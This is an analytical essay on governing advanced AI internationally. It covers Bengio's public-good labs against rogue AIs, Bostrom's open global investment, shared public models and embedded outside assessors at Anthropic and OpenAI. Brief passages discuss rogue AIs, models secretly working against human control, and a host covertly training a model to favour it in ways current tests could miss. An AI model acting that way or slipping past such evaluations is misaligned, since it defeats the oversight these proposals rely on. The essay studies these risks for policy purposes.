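*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes that a group of democracies fund independent non-profit laboratories to build AI that can defend people against "rogue AIs", meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a human intended them to. Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* presents this network of laboratories as a plan B in case regulation fails.

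The laboratories would share discoveries with one another but keep their defensive methods from the public, so that attackers could not design around them. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards, and perhaps pool computing power and some of the funding. The laboratories would pass any safe and useful results, for example in medicine, on to universities or companies.

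Bengio favours having several laboratories mainly to avoid a single point of failure. If one of the democracies became a dictatorship, the others would have AI of comparable strength. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, that AI would face several good ones instead of dominating the world.

The second claim depends on how well defence works. Suppose each laboratory has a 1% chance of creating a rogue AI in a given year. With ten independent laboratories, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6%. The network is safer than a single laboratory with the same 1% risk only if the other nine contain the rogue AI about nine times out of ten. That might be realistic for a computer virus that defenders can block, but much less so for an engineered disease, which can spread before anyone has a vaccine. Laboratories that share their methods may also have the same hidden flaw.

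The case about dictatorship is stronger, because the surviving laboratories would only have to be capable enough to stop the new dictator from dominating their countries, not to win a fight. The network protects against this better than MacAskill's plan, which gives the United States half the chips and a majority of the votes. However, a member that captured the umbrella organisation could control the laboratories through its shared computing power and standards.

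Funding is the harder problem because the network would protect even countries that pay nothing. The laboratories would also have to keep up with companies that earn money from their models. Bengio rejects commercial funding because investors would push for market share and discourage sharing, but without it the laboratories would depend permanently on governments, each of which could leave the others to pay.

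### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom would leave development to private companies and let foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival powers, buy shares in them. Any one country's stake might be capped at 20%. The host government would still regulate the company and could stop it from releasing an unsafe product. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom is not strongly committed to the idea, and thinks the present situation roughly approximates it.

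The proposal relies on property law, which courts and investors have tested for centuries, instead of new institutions that might fail under pressure. It also discourages the host government from seizing the company if American pension funds and wealthy Americans own much of it, because they will resist a seizure that destroys the value of their shares. That protection is weaker if the government takes only foreigners' shares or compensates its own citizens.

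Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to argue that the model is fairer than a project owned by the United States alone. The coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's people, all had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

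The comparison is a better measure of who shares the profits than of who has control. In one version of the plan, an ordinary share has one vote and a founder's share has 1,000. If the public held a million ordinary shares and the founders held 1,000 founder's shares, the founders would be entitled to 0.1% of the profits but would have half of the votes. Bostrom offers these share classes only as an illustration and would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread.

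Many countries could not afford much influence under this model. At a valuation of $1 trillion, 1% of a company costs $10 billion, more than the governments of many poor countries spend in a year. Charities could buy shares on behalf of poor people, but someone would have to fund them. The model also protects the fortunes of founders and early investors, even if their companies made the world less safe. A government could tax very large gains more heavily, but a tax close to 100% would be the confiscation that the model is meant to prevent.

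Property rights would not have prevented the American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, because the order left shareholdings intact. A foreign investor could own a fifth of the company, collect its share of the profits and still be unable to use the company's best model. Bostrom's other protections would help more. If some of the company's data centres were abroad, the countries hosting them could seize them as a last resort. A treaty guaranteeing service to investors' countries would be better still, though it would limit the power of the company's home country to withdraw a dangerous model.

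Investment reduces one kind of free-riding, because people who want the profits must help pay for development. It does less to reduce free-riding on safety work that benefits everyone. Bostrom expects shareholders to care about the technology's wider effects on their lives, and most would be worse off after a catastrophe. But someone with a thousandth of the shares has only a small say in preventing one, and may sell them before the danger becomes clear.

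### Public models for middle powers

Countries that cannot lead in AI development could build models that nobody can take away from them. Swiss public institutions built Apertus, an open-source language model, and a coalition of laboratories and cloud companies offers free access to it. According to Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, computers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore or Australia may answer a request. If one government ordered the computers in its country to stop, those elsewhere could continue.

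Taylor and Tan accept that such models trail the frontier, so they propose an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European governments created in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. An international public-private laboratory would do the expensive first stage of training, called pretraining, and give away the resulting models. National laboratories could then move up to 70% of their pretraining money into adapting and distributing these shared models.

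If seven laboratories each spend 100 units on pretraining, they could each put 30 into a joint model. Its budget would be 210, more than twice what any of them could afford alone, and together they would have 490 left for adaptation. A company that spent 1,000 on its next model would still be far ahead.

Airbus is a misleading precedent in one respect, because airlines have to pay for its aircraft, whereas anyone can download an open model. Middle powers can already use Chinese open-weight models for free. Their best reason to pay for their own is insurance in case Chinese companies stop releasing new ones. A government may value that insurance enough to contribute even though others benefit too.

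The more the plan succeeded, the worse it would make misuse. A public model that is a year behind adds little to what attackers can already download, but one at the frontier would offer the strongest available capabilities and could not be recalled once released. Middle powers could preserve much of their independence by hosting the most dangerous models at several sites and releasing the rest. They would then need rules on who controls the hosted models, and would face a smaller version of MacAskill's problem.

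### Assessors inside the companies

Members of any shared project need a way to check whether the others are following the rules. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began a related experiment by letting outside assessors work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, had started to receive "employee-like access". The aim is to narrow the gap between what a company and outsiders know about its systems.

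*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto the six assessors' reports. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what assessors could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

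Under such an arrangement, assessors can publicly disagree with the company that gave them access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the assessors agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. Unlike the company, however, they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

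The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know when they are relying on evidence they cannot check.

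OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.

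Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on which Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

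Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

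A joint project could solve the problem of evidence being removed from assessors' reports more easily than a company can. Companies fear that their secrets will reach competitors, but the founding governments are partners, so they could all receive the full report, with cuts only in the public version. The host could then not hide an abuse from the other members by calling it confidential. The other founders should also choose the assessors and pay them several years in advance. Companies currently choose their own assessors, which gives those who hope to be invited back a reason to be lenient.

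Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person, so the assessors would also need to check whether the host had secretly trained it to favour the host. Current tests could miss this. Apollo is studying whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, but a model trained this way would be doing what some of its developers intended. To detect such training, assessors would have to examine the training data and question the people who prepared it, so they would need free access to employees.

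Assessors would remain under the host's laws while on its territory, and an order like the one of June 2026 could remove every foreign assessor in an afternoon. The treaty could discourage this by letting the other founders withhold the chips' next daily permission until the assessors were back inside.
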